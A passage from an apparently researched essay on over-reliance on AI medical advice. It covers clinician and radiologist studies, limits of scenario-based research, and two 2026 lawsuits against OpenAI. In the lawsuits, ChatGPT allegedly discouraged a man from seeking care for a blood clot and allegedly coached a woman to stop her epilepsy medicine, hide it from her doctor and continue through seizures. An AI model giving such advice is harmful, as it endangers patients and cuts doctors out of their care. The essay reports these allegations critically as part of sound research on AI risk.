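NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The effect on those who read the wrong advice was therefore probably larger.

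The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not fully protect doctors. It can't show whether the training helped, because it had no group without AI and no group of untrained doctors. Its scores also can't be compared with the 39% of laypeople who gave up a correct answer in Kopka and colleagues' trial, because the doctors did not give initial answers.

A study of radiologists allows a better comparison by experience, although it used a simulated image-reading system instead of a chatbot. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell more among inexperienced readers (from 79.7% to 19.8%) than among very experienced ones (from 82.3% to 45.5%). Another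 review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, likewise reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often.

### One's own chest pain

Someone reading a scenario about chest pain is given the symptoms in order, with a duration for each. A person with real chest pain has to work these out alone and decide whether the ache in their arm is worth mentioning. Bean and colleagues added irrelevant details to make their scenarios more realistic, but participants could still reread the scenarios at any time.

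A patient in pain also has evidence that a written case lacks, because the pain may spread or ease while the chatbot is replying. A patient who feels worse has a reason to reject "wait until morning" that no study participant had. However, a brief improvement or embarrassment about calling an ambulance for nothing could make false reassurance more convincing. Bean and colleagues state that their study did not account for the urgency and stress of life-threatening symptoms.

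Some patients cannot judge their own symptoms or type. Someone having a stroke may be confused, so a relative often uses the phone instead. The relative's position is closer to that of a study participant, because both are judging somebody else's symptoms.

Researchers have seldom observed what real patients do. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, found that studies of symptom checking relied largely on what people said they intended to do. In some of these studies, people said they would follow a chatbot's advice less readily than a doctor's.

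One exception is *Directional AI Advice* (2026), an experiment that gave real patients access to a chatbot before a clinic visit. Their doctors prescribed less medicine and ordered more tests, in line with the chatbot's cautious advice. This is evidence that a chatbot's advice can influence actual care, but these patients had already decided to see a doctor.

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined real conversations in four countries, including India and Nigeria. In each country, more than half of users received at least one response that the researchers classed as high-risk. The study does not show how many users acted on those responses.

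### Lawsuits over delayed care

The best-known accounts of people acting on such advice come from lawsuits, which present one side's version. In July 2026 Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI over a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that nearly killed him. *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (CBS News, 2026) reports his allegation that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for his earlier symptoms. If that is true, his is a case of over-reliance. He also deferred to ChatGPT if he would otherwise have gone to hospital. Only he can say whether he would have gone, and knowing how the illness turned out may affect his answer.

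A second lawsuit describes something closer to deference. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that a family is suing OpenAI over the death of a woman whom ChatGPT had allegedly coached to stop taking her epilepsy medicine. She was a 31-year-old software engineer from Seattle. *אל תספרי לרופא* (גואטה, 2026), an article on the Israeli news site ynet, reports her parents' allegation that the chatbot told her to hide the plan from her doctor and to continue with it even when she had seizures. OpenAI responded that newer versions are better at recognising situations that need urgent attention.

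If the allegations are true, she followed the advice despite the seizures, which were direct physical evidence against it. Hiding the plan would also have kept the person best placed to contradict it from doing so. But she followed the plan over time, so the case shows little about decisions made in minutes.

Lawsuits, like news reports about navigation, leave out the successes. Bean and colleagues note that stories of patients correctly diagnosing themselves with a chatbot are now common.
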